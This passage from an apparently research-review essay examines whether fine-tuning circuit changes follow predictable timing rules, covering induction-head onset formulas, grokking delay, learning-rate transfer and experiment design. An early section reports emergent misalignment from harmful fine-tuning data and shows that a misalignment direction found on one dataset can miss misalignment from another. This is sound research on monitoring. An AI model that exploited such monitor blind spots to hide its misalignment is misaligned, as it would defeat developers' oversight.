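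Losses on different datasets still aren't comparable, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a particular loss marks an onset. They found a gradual relationship, which gives no reason to expect a threshold.

### The format of the data changes the result

Differences in learning speed also don't explain why medical advice is much more effective than insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suspected that the format of the examples matters as well as their content. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a question about donating blood became a request to complete a function, with the same wrong advice in the answer. They also rewrote a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music as code, and turned the insecure code into requests for advice.

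Misalignment was lower in the code format for every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. Two studies could therefore use equally harmful content and still disagree about whether a model becomes misaligned. But if the models learned the two formats to different degrees, some of the drop could reflect training progress rather than the format itself.

The likely explanation is that the usual test questions look more like requests for advice than like code. Li and colleagues measured how far the original model's internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training prompts. The farther a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the layer where the relationship was strongest in each case. A test of distant questions would therefore tend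 to show a weaker effect, and could miss an onset that closer questions would reveal.

The results also cast doubt on using one internal signal to monitor misalignment from any dataset. Previous work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop similar directions of misalignment in their internal activity. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the cosine similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

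Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found with insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. A developer who monitors for misalignment using a direction found with one dataset could therefore miss its onset on another, and removing that direction to correct the model could increase misalignment.

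## Has the timing of a circuit change been predicted in advance?

Researchers have predicted when one kind of circuit forms during pretraining, but nobody seems to have predicted when fine-tuning will reorganize a circuit. The closest attempt in fine-tuning is the gpt-neo-125m forecast of the learning rate at which one word overtakes a near-synonym. The pretraining results show what a working correction looks like and which settings it has to include.

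### A formula for when induction heads form

An induction head is an attention head that copies a continuation from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. This normally takes two layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head then attends to the word marked "Ada". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that these heads form abruptly during training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

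Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the step at which this happens. They trained small language models on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size and the context size (the number of tokens in each training sequence). At each checkpoint, they showed the model a random sequence twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the right earlier token. The onset was the point where the best head's score stopped being flat and started to climb. It roughly followed

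*U* = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Here *U* is the number of steps, *B* is the batch size, *C* is the context size, and *T* is a constant equal to *e*^13.26, or about 574,000. The table uses the formula with a context size of 1,024 tokens. The measured onsets are averages over three seeds, converted from what appear to be base-10 logarithms in the paper.

| Batch size | Predicted steps | Measured steps | Predicted tokens |
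|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million |
| 512 | 780 | 810 | 407 million |

Only the weighted combination *U* × *B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62 stays constant, so neither a fixed number of steps nor a fixed number of tokens would work as a threshold. Doubling the batch size lowers the predicted number of steps by 23%. It would have no effect if only steps mattered, and would halve the number if only tokens did. Going from a batch of 16 to one of 512 cuts the predicted steps to about a quarter but multiplies the tokens by nearly nine.

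The measured onsets fell faster than this curve predicts between batch sizes of 16 and 128, then barely fell between 128 and 512. The formula doesn't account for this flattening, so it may predict onsets that are too early for batch sizes well above 512.

### How good is the prediction?

Across 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion weights, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers are a number of steps multiplied by *B* × *C*, which varied about 4,000-fold between models. Predicting steps is harder. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the constants on 28 models and predicted the other seven, repeating this for five different groups of seven, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in onset.

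All the models were trained before any constants were fitted, so no configuration was predicted before it was trained. Some of the held-out predictions may also have been easy. Six of the 35 models were Pythia models with the same batch and context sizes, so the formula gives them all the same onset. If one of these was held out and the others were not, the fit had already used its configuration.

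The onset varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 2% to 16% in the six repeated configurations. Adding model size to the formula did not improve it, but the uncertainty is wide enough that a model ten times as large could have an onset about a quarter earlier or a third later.

More seriously, the formula doesn't include the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models at a peak rate of 0.0005, so they could not measure its effect. Changing the batch size also changed the learning-rate schedule, because each run ended after a billion tokens. The onset came about 5% of the way through the run with a batch size of 16, but more than 40% of the way through with a batch size of 512, when the learning rate had already started to fall.

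Whether a longer context speeds up or slows down learning depends on the task. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to read a list of pairs and then recall the partner of one item. This task also needs an induction head, but doubling the length of the list made learning take nearly five times as long. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula for ordinary text, doubling the context cuts the number of steps by 35%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts provide more text and more repetition per step but also make the right earlier word harder to find. They suspect that this difficulty could outweigh the benefits once contexts are long enough, and their formula would then fail.

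### Why the Pythia models agree

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Several circuit components appeared at similar points in training across the models. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which help a model work out which of two people receives an object, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

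The Pythia models can't establish that this is a token threshold that transfers between model sizes, though it looks like one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every size on the same data in the same order, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. Every model therefore reaches two billion tokens at about step 1,000 and at the same point in the data, so the onset could depend on the number of tokens, the number of steps or the position in the data.

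The order of the data is the least likely cause. Howe (2026) found in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint in five Pythia models, even though some had trained on a version of the dataset without near-duplicates. But only experiments that vary the batch size, like those of Aoyama and colleagues, can separate the effect of training steps from that of tokens.

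The learning rate complicates the comparison further. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the peak rate is the only training setting that differs between Pythia sizes. It falls from 0.001 in the 70-million-weight model to 0.00016 in the 2.8-billion-weight model. The warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, so induction heads form while the rate is still rising. In a linear warm-up, intrinsic time grows with the square of the number of steps, so a sixfold difference in the peak rate would shift the onset by a factor of only about 2.5. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, which could hide much of that shift. Larger models might also need less intrinsic time to form induction heads, which would offset their lower rates.

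The regular timing applied only to when a component first appeared. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, one head began acting as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept solving the task in the same way. These later swaps resemble reorganization during fine-tuning more closely than a circuit's first formation does, but Tigges and colleagues report no common timing for them.

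### Forecasts made during a run

Howe predicted the timing of a circuit change in advance, but used measurements taken during the run and not its settings alone. In the main experiment, 30 two-layer transformers learned an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. The ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A previous-token head always formed first, typically 975 steps earlier. Before training new models, Howe fixed a rule that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token head. The rule was right for all ten models with a wider network and for nine of ten trained on another artificial language.

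The gap did not stay fixed when Howe then changed the pace of training. It became 2.27 times as long when he halved the learning rate and 2.35 times as long when he halved the batch size. The ratio between the two onsets was more stable. Copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the previous-token head formed. Howe fixed a new range of 1.11 to 1.36 times, so if the head forms at step 5,000, copying should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. He then tested this range at a new learning rate, and all five models fell within it.

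This is a form of rescaled transfer in which the correction is based on the model's own progress. It also raises doubts about using Aoyama and colleagues' formula elsewhere. If the onset moved about as much as the gap did, halving the batch size more than doubled the number of steps before the onset, while their formula predicts an increase of only 29%.

However, the warning sign has to be specific to the circuit. Howe designed another language in which previous-token heads were useful by themselves, and prevented induction from developing. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten of these runs. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying behaviour. A pretrained language model would pose the same problem because it already has previous-token heads, which would trigger the simple rule before fine-tuning began.

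For grokking, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, offer a formula that does include the learning rate. Once a network has memorized its training data, weight decay gradually shrinks its weights, and the network generalizes at about the time they reach a certain size:

delay = log(*V*(memorized) / *V*(general)) / (2κηλ)

*V* is the squared size of the weights at each of the two moments, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and κ corrects for the training algorithm. Halving either η or λ therefore doubles the delay. The researchers measured κ and *V*(general) in one setting and used them to predict the delay in 26 other runs. The predictions were off by 17.7% on average. The delays spanned a 41-fold range and varied by about 20% between runs with identical settings.

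Within one architecture, this is good evidence for rescaled transfer. But κ ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across four architectures, so a new architecture needs its own measurement of κ, as in formula-only transfer. The learning rate has a weaker effect in the rule Kataria fitted to simpler networks. This may be partly because Kataria measured the whole time to generalization, while Truong and colleagues measured only the delay after memorization.

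### What changes when the model is already trained

The constant in the induction-head formula describes models that start from random weights. For fine-tuning with a batch size of 32 and a context of 512 tokens, the formula would give an onset at about step 3,300. In Wang and colleagues' 250-step arithmetic runs, circuits changed most near the beginning. Pretrained language models also already have induction heads, so there may be no onset to predict during fine-tuning.

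A model may also start fine-tuning with only part of the circuit it needs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes experiments that controlled selected internal activity while a small transformer trained, and identifies three parts of the induction circuit that each develop smoothly. The interaction of these parts may explain why the whole circuit appears suddenly. If a pretrained model already had two of them, the onset would presumably depend on how long the third takes to develop. A developer would then need to know which parts are missing before using any formula to predict the onset.

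How long a network takes to adapt also depends on the new task. Sager and colleagues trained addition networks that adapted quickly to tasks needing only a new readout, whichever circuit they started with. On subtraction, however, networks with a distributed circuit took more than twice as long as those with a concentrated one. A single constant for each pretrained model would therefore not be enough to predict the timing.

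The exponents in the formula may be more likely to transfer than the constant. Larger batches also reduce noise in fine-tuning, so doubling the batch size could reduce the number of steps, but by less than half. However, the exponent can depend on how the onset is measured. Aoyama and colleagues found that doubling the batch size cut the number of steps by 23% when they measured the onset by attention, and by 34% when they measured it by how often the model copied correctly.

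### Learning rates can transfer in post-training

A related quantity, the best learning rate, does transfer between some fine-tuning runs after the right correction. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found the best rate while training only the last layer of a model, then predicted the best rate for training more layers. Their rule depends on the number format of the weights:

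- with a 32-bit copy of the weights, the best rate is proportional to 1/*k*
- with weights stored only in bf16, it is proportional to 1/√*k*

Here *k* is the number of layers trained. The explanation assumes that each layer contributes about equally to the fall in the loss, and that the best learning rate η keeps the total fall per step roughly constant. With 32-bit weights, the fall is proportional to *k*η, so η has to shrink as 1/*k*. In bf16, rounding cancels many small updates, and the share that survives is roughly proportional to η. The fall is then proportional to *k*η², so η has to shrink as 1/√*k*.

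For a 32-layer programming model, the best learning rate for one layer was about 0.00024 with 32-bit weights and 0.00035 in bf16. The rates predicted by the rules for the whole model were 0.0000076 and 0.000061, an eightfold difference due to the number format alone. Models trained on all layers at these rates solved 64% of the programming problems in a test set, compared with 66.5% for a released model fine-tuned on the same data. The rules also held approximately for preference training and reinforcement learning.

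Corrections for LoRA rank depend on similar details. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate under one initialization of LoRA's matrices but leaves it about the same under another. With the second initialization, Chen and colleagues could use the best LoRA learning rate for one layer in full fine-tuning of that layer without adjusting it.

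These results suggest that a correction should keep the effect of each step constant, rather than the learning rate. If Chen and colleagues' explanation is right, runs that train different numbers of layers should reduce the loss by a similar amount per step once the learning rate is scaled. An onset that depends on the loss might then come at a similar step. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure onsets or circuits, or study how batch size or weight decay transfers.

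Predicting the best learning rate also requires less precision than predicting when a circuit will start to reorganize. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, about a tenth of the predicted rates for an unseen dataset were off by a factor of three or more. Yet using one LoRA learning rate, 0.001, for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion weights raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate for each model. A developer who has to stop training before a circuit reorganizes could not tolerate a threefold error in the predicted step.

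## What experiments would establish a transferable rule?

To establish a transferable rule, researchers would have to vary the training settings independently across many fine-tuning runs and find a measure of progress that has a similar value in each run when the circuits change. They would then have to use that measure to predict when circuits will change in model families they had not yet trained. Nobody seems to have done this for circuits, but studies of other questions have worked out most of the methods.

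### Why one shared learning rate is not a fair control

Comparing two models or methods at the same learning rate can be unfair, because each may need a different rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared standard LoRA with nine variants, some with large reported improvements over it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, at learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. When each method had its own best rate, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other on mathematics problems, although those rates differed by up to 18-fold.

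The results for Gemma-3-1B show how using the same learning rate for different methods can reverse a comparison between them. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that initializes the added matrices from the main directions of the pretrained weights.

| Learning rate | Accuracy, standard LoRA | Accuracy, PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

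PiSSA scores clearly higher at the lowest learning rate and clearly lower at the highest, but the two methods' best scores differ by only 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 earlier LoRA papers had used a fixed learning rate. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) separately reviewed 64 method papers. Only seven documented choosing from at least three learning rates per method on separate validation data, and only nine documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival.

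Giving each model its best learning rate makes final scores comparable but not onset steps, which would still depend on the rate. A study of timing therefore has to measure the onset at several learning rates in every model.

Even then, correcting for step size may not be enough. In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, Zhu (2026) studied distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The study compared training on every token of the small model's answers with training on only the 5% of tokens where the two models disagreed most. Under full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000002, training on every token scored 3.6 points higher, a gap that could have been chance. At 0.00001, it scored 34 points higher.

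In Zhu's LoRA runs, the different versions moved the weights equally far per step at a given learning rate, to within 2.2%, although their raw error signals differed 15-fold. The steps went in different directions, so rescaling the rate could not have made the versions equivalent. Two fine-tuning tasks could likewise have the same intrinsic time but reorganize a circuit at different points. However, Zhu didn't find the effect of the rate on a second mathematics dataset under LoRA, though that test was too small to detect a modest effect.

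### A sweep that separates steps from examples

A suitable sweep would cover four learning rates, three batch sizes, two schedules (constant and decaying) and four dataset sizes. The smaller datasets should be random subsets of the largest, repeated so that every run has enough steps. At 32 examples per step, 400 steps could be one pass through 12,800 problems or 16 passes through 800. If a circuit reorganized at the same step in both runs, the number of different examples would not affect the timing within that range.

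Changing the other settings distinguishes between the remaining explanations. Suppose the onset comes at step 100 in a reference run with a constant learning rate. The table shows the step at which it would come after each change.

| What the onset depends on | Batch size doubled | Learning rate doubled | Rate falls linearly to zero over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
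| Examples processed | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Intrinsic time | 100 | 50 | 117 |
| Sum of squared learning rates | 100 | 25 | 148 |

The last row applies if the weights move randomly. Doubling the learning rate distinguishes the last two explanations more clearly than changing the schedule does, so the experiments should test more learning rates than schedules.

Varying one setting at a time from a single baseline can miss interactions, though it takes fewer runs. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular addition with every combination of four design choices, using ten seeds for each. One choice forced the model's internal activity to a fixed size. With weight decay, the runs that generalized took 8 to 37 times as long to do so without this constraint. But models with the constraint never generalized within 50,000 epochs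 if they had neither weight decay nor normalized output weights, another of the four choices. A researcher varying only the constraint could have found it extremely helpful or useless, depending on the baseline.

Xia's 80 CLIP runs also covered every combination of their settings, but a study of onsets needs measurements during each run as well.

### The cost, and how to reduce it

The four settings have 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 96 combinations. With five seeds each, that makes 480 runs for one model and task, or 11,520 for six models and four tasks.

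The experiment would take more compute than the number of runs suggests, because runs at lower learning rates have to be longer. If each of the four rates is double the one before, a run at the lowest rate needs eight times as many steps as one at the highest to reach the same intrinsic time, or 64 times as many if the weights move randomly. A run of 250 steps at the highest rate would therefore become 2,000 or 16,000 steps at the lowest. Five seeds is also a small number. If a circuit reorganizes in 30% of runs at some setting, there is a 17% chance that it reorganizes in none of the five.

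A fractional design needs fewer runs than a full grid because it tests only a balanced selection of the combinations. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains that single settings and pairs of settings usually have the largest effects, so a full grid uses many runs to measure interactions among three or more settings, which rarely matter. For example, *Deep Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization with Orthogonal Array Tuning* (Zhang, 2019) reduced the 27 combinations of three settings with three values each to nine, while still testing every pair of values from two different settings once.

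The drawback is aliasing, which means certain effects can't be separated using the selected runs. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. With those 16, the joint effect of any two changes can't be distinguished from the joint effect of the other three. Training each combination with a second seed couldn't remove this ambiguity, but it improved the noise estimate. The new estimate was about a sixth of the first, and several effects that had looked like chance turned out to be real.

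For circuit onsets, researchers could run the full grid of 480 runs on one model and task. For each of the other 23 pairs of model and task, they could use only the lowest and highest value of each setting and run a balanced half of the 16 resulting combinations. With five seeds per combination, each pair would need 40 runs. The total would be 480 + 23 × 40 = 1,400 runs, about 12% of the full sweep.

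Each set of eight combinations could not separate the joint effect of learning rate and batch size from that of schedule and dataset size. Running the full grid on one model would show which joint effect mattered in that model and whether the onset changed steadily between the extreme values. But if the joint effects differed between models, the researchers would have to add the missing combinations for those models.

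### Measuring when a circuit changes

The sweep needs a continuous score, because a list of circuit members can change suddenly when a component drifts across a cut-off. One possible score is

*R*(*t*) = ½ Σ |*aᵢ*(*t*) − *aᵢ*(0)|

Here *aᵢ*(*t*) is component *i*'s share of the total effect on the task at step *t*, using the absolute value of each effect. *R* is 0 if every component has the same share as at the start, and 1 if the whole effect comes from components that had no share at the start. Suppose two heads start with shares of 60% and 40%. If the first falls to 30% and a new head takes over the other 30%, *R* is 0.3. If the effects of both original heads double instead, *R* stays at 0.

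Strengthening only one of the heads is reweighting, but it would still raise *R*. Researchers should therefore also test whether the old circuit can still do the task, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for circuits with different members. They should calculate *R* for connections as well as components, because connections changed more in the arithmetic runs.

Checkpoints should be close together in relative terms. If each comes about 10% later than the last, a run needs about 50 checkpoints between steps 10 and 1,000, and the onset is uncertain by at most 10%. Measuring the circuit at every checkpoint of 1,400 runs would take 70,000 measurements, which could easily require more compute than the training.

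Control runs would use the same settings but unrelated data, such as general text of similar length. If the circuit changed equally early in those runs, the cause would be continued training in general rather than the new task. Measuring the unchanged model on several sets of prompts would show how far *R* rises through sampling noise alone.

The researchers should also define onset before they see the results. They could define it as the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which *R* exceeds the level that 95% of control runs stay below. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) chose its step cut-off between early and delayed generalization after seeing the data. This did little harm because the two groups of runs were far apart, but fine-tuning runs may not have such a gap.

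A study of circuits should also report whether each change lasted as well as when it began, because a model can cross a threshold and later fall back. Hampton and colleagues trained 50 two-layer models, all of which passed 95% accuracy at some point. Later, 29 of them fell back to 95% or below at least once, and seven finished there.

### Runs that have not changed yet

Some runs will end before their circuit reorganizes, and leaving them out makes the average onset too early. In Hampton and colleagues' experiments, only 8 of 25 one-layer baseline models generalized within 50,000 epochs, after 37,350 epochs on average. Treating the other 17 as if they generalized at 50,000 epochs raises the average to 45,952, and even that is too low if any of them would have generalized later.

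Some studies filter their runs much more heavily. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 1,000 runs on one task, found 105 that met all its criteria, and analysed the first 30. This was reasonable because it needed thousands of altered copies of each run, but selecting runs this way would badly bias an estimate of how long a change usually takes.

Time-to-event analysis, also called survival analysis, keeps unfinished runs and records them as "not yet". Its standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applied to problem-solving programs that researchers had stopped before they found an answer. It estimates the share of runs that are still unchanged at time *t* as

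*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

The product covers every onset time up to *t*. At each one, *dᵢ* is the number of runs that change, and *nᵢ* is the number that were still training and unchanged just before it.

Suppose three runs change at steps 100, 200 and 300, while two others end unchanged at steps 250 and 400. The estimated share of runs still unchanged falls to 4/5 at step 100, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 at step 200, and to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 at step 300. So about 70% of runs would have changed by step 300. Counting the run that ended at step 250 as permanently stable would give 60%, and leaving out both unchanged runs would give 100%.

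When an onset falls between two checkpoints, its timing is also only partly known. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this interval censoring, and some methods use the whole interval instead of assuming that the change came exactly at the later checkpoint.

The label "not yet" has to match the measure of progress. In the earlier example, the run whose learning rate decayed over 150 steps ended too early in intrinsic time to rule out an onset at 100. The standard method also assumes that the reason for ending a run is unrelated to its onset. Ending runs at a planned length satisfies this assumption, but ending them when their loss stops improving might not.

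Even a long run can end before a network generalizes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* held the total size of the weights 30% above its usual value at generalization. At the paper's standard learning rate, no run had generalized by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. Truong and colleagues had found that none of six networks generalized when they froze the size of the weights or removed weight decay. Some of those networks may only have needed more training.

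### Which clock makes the onsets coincide?

The decisive test is to compare all the runs on several measures of training progress: steps, examples processed, intrinsic time, weight distance, output divergence and training loss. If one of these measures governs reorganization, onsets that are far apart in steps should occur at nearly the same value of that measure.

A good model for this test is *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, in which Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared pretraining losses. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on generated images and chess games, with longer runs for the larger models. The original loss curves were far apart. The researchers then expressed the computation used as a share of each run's total and rescaled the loss:

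normalized loss = (loss − *L*₀) / (final loss − *L*₀)

Here *L*₀ is the estimated loss that would remain no matter how large the model was or how long it trained. After this correction, the curves nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed, the normalized curves varied less between models for much of training than one model's original curves varied between random seeds.

The test also detected wrong corrections. In a simpler type of network, Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for every width instead of adjusting it. The curves no longer coincided, even for small networks whose final losses were almost identical. For circuits, the equivalent comparison would be

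spread ratio = variation in clock reading between settings / variation between seeds

with both variations measured at the onset. A ratio near 1 would mean that the clock accounts for everything except chance. The researchers couldn't copy the normalization exactly, because it uses each run's own final loss and so forces all the curves to meet at the end. Dividing each run's steps by its own onset would likewise make any set of onsets coincide.

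A clock that barely changes during part of training can also seem to predict onsets more accurately than it does. Suppose the training loss falls only from 1.00 to 0.98 between steps 500 and 2,000. Every onset in that period would occur at nearly the same loss, but a developer who used that loss to predict the step could be wrong by a factor of four. Researchers should therefore convert each clock's predictions into steps before comparing their errors.

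A line can also fit well overall and still have large errors. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) fitted a straight line to the time to generalize against 1/learning rate, with an R² of 0.92. But the fitted line gives a negative time at the highest learning rate, and lowering the rate 20-fold across the sweep made generalization take about 120 times as long. The true increase could be larger, because one of the five runs at the lowest rate never generalized.

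### A worked example, and its limits

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* comes closest to the decisive test in fine-tuning, though it measured behaviour and representations. The experiment used five combinations of learning rate and batch size, with three seeds each, and tested the model every two steps. The model's recall of old facts reached the low point described earlier anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but always when the model knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts.

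Accuracy on the new facts was therefore a much better measure of progress than steps in those settings, but it didn't transfer further. When the model had to learn facts about 125 new people instead of 500, the lowest point came at 89% accuracy instead of 38%. Adding neuron layers to the model moved it to between 23% and 33%. A simplified model suggested a better measure, based on the part of the internal activity that is specific to each new fact. Recall began to recover when that part started to favour the right answers. This held when the researchers changed the learning rate, the batch size or the number of facts. The sweep should therefore vary tasks and architectures as well as training settings, because a measure that looks reliable may be a proxy for something more fundamental.

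Other studies give reason to doubt that weight distance or output divergence will predict forgetting in every setting. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) used weight change to choose among runs with nearly the best accuracy on a new task. The chosen run had kept only 23.0% of the model's general ability, while another had kept 86.2%. Output divergence predicted forgetting well for Shenfeld and colleagues but gave mixed results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). Greater divergence accompanied more forgetting on one dataset but often less on another. Each comparison had only six data points.

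Even if every onset occurs at the same value of some measure, that measure may not cause the change. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that networks trained at different learning rates began to generalize at the same weight size. Yet networks whose weights were held at other sizes also generalized, but at different times. A similar test for circuits would hold the weight distance just below its supposed threshold and continue training. If the circuit still reorganized, reaching the threshold would not be necessary, though the distance could still be a useful predictor in ordinary runs.

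### Predicting new model families

A rule that fits every run in the sweep must still be tested on new ones. If the six models came from three families, with two sizes in each, researchers could fit the rule on two families and use it to predict the results for the third. They should publish the predictions before training the third family's models. Holding out individual runs would be a weaker test, because some would have near-duplicates among the fitted runs, as the Pythia models did in the induction-head regression.

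Zhu's study shows why it matters to fix the rules in advance. With three seeds, one difference between two training methods was 5.4 points, just short of the significance cut-off. Zhu then added two seeds to one of the methods, at both learning rates, under rules set before those runs, and the difference shrank to 2.4 points. Without those rules, it would have been easy to add runs selectively and report an inflated effect.

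A circuit rule should predict onset about as accurately as the variation between runs that differ only in seed allows, and clearly better than a simple guess such as the median onset step in the fitted runs. Truong and colleagues came about that close to the noise level when they predicted grokking delays for new training settings, but their average error rose to 23.3% when they included new architectures and tasks.

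### Which results would support each kind of transfer?

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The onset comes at the same step in every setting, task and model family | Fixed-number transfer |
| Onsets coincide after correcting for known settings, and the same constant predicts a new family | Rescaled transfer |
| The same formula works within each model, but its constant has to be measured again | Formula-only transfer |
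| Onsets are sharp, but no clock makes them coincide | Thresholds exist but do not transfer |
| The circuit changes gradually, and the onset depends mainly on the chosen cut-off | No threshold |

A fixed threshold would transfer only if the onset step varied no more across an eightfold change in learning rate than it does between random seeds. To test whether only the formula transfers, researchers would measure its constant in one setting of a new model, then predict the onset in that model's other settings. If each model also needed a new exponent, the formula would not transfer either.

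A developer could use the rule to forecast the onset before training only if its clock is known by then, as steps, examples and intrinsic time are. Weight distance, output divergence and training loss are known only during the run, so a developer could use a constant in one of those units to decide when to stop, but not to predict how long the run could safely be.

Researchers could distinguish a threshold from gradual change by doubling the cut-off for *R* and measuring how far the onset step moves. The onset step would double if *R* rises steadily from the start, but would hardly move if the circuit stays stable and then reorganizes quickly. Steady change in every run would be strong evidence against a threshold within the tested range, though a jump could still occur before the first checkpoint or after the last.

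A gradual change could still follow a transferable rule. If the whole curves of *R* coincided when plotted against the same measure of training progress, including for a family whose curve the researchers had predicted beforehand, a developer could estimate how much of a circuit had changed at any point in training. The developer would have to decide how much change to accept, because the curve would have no natural stopping point.
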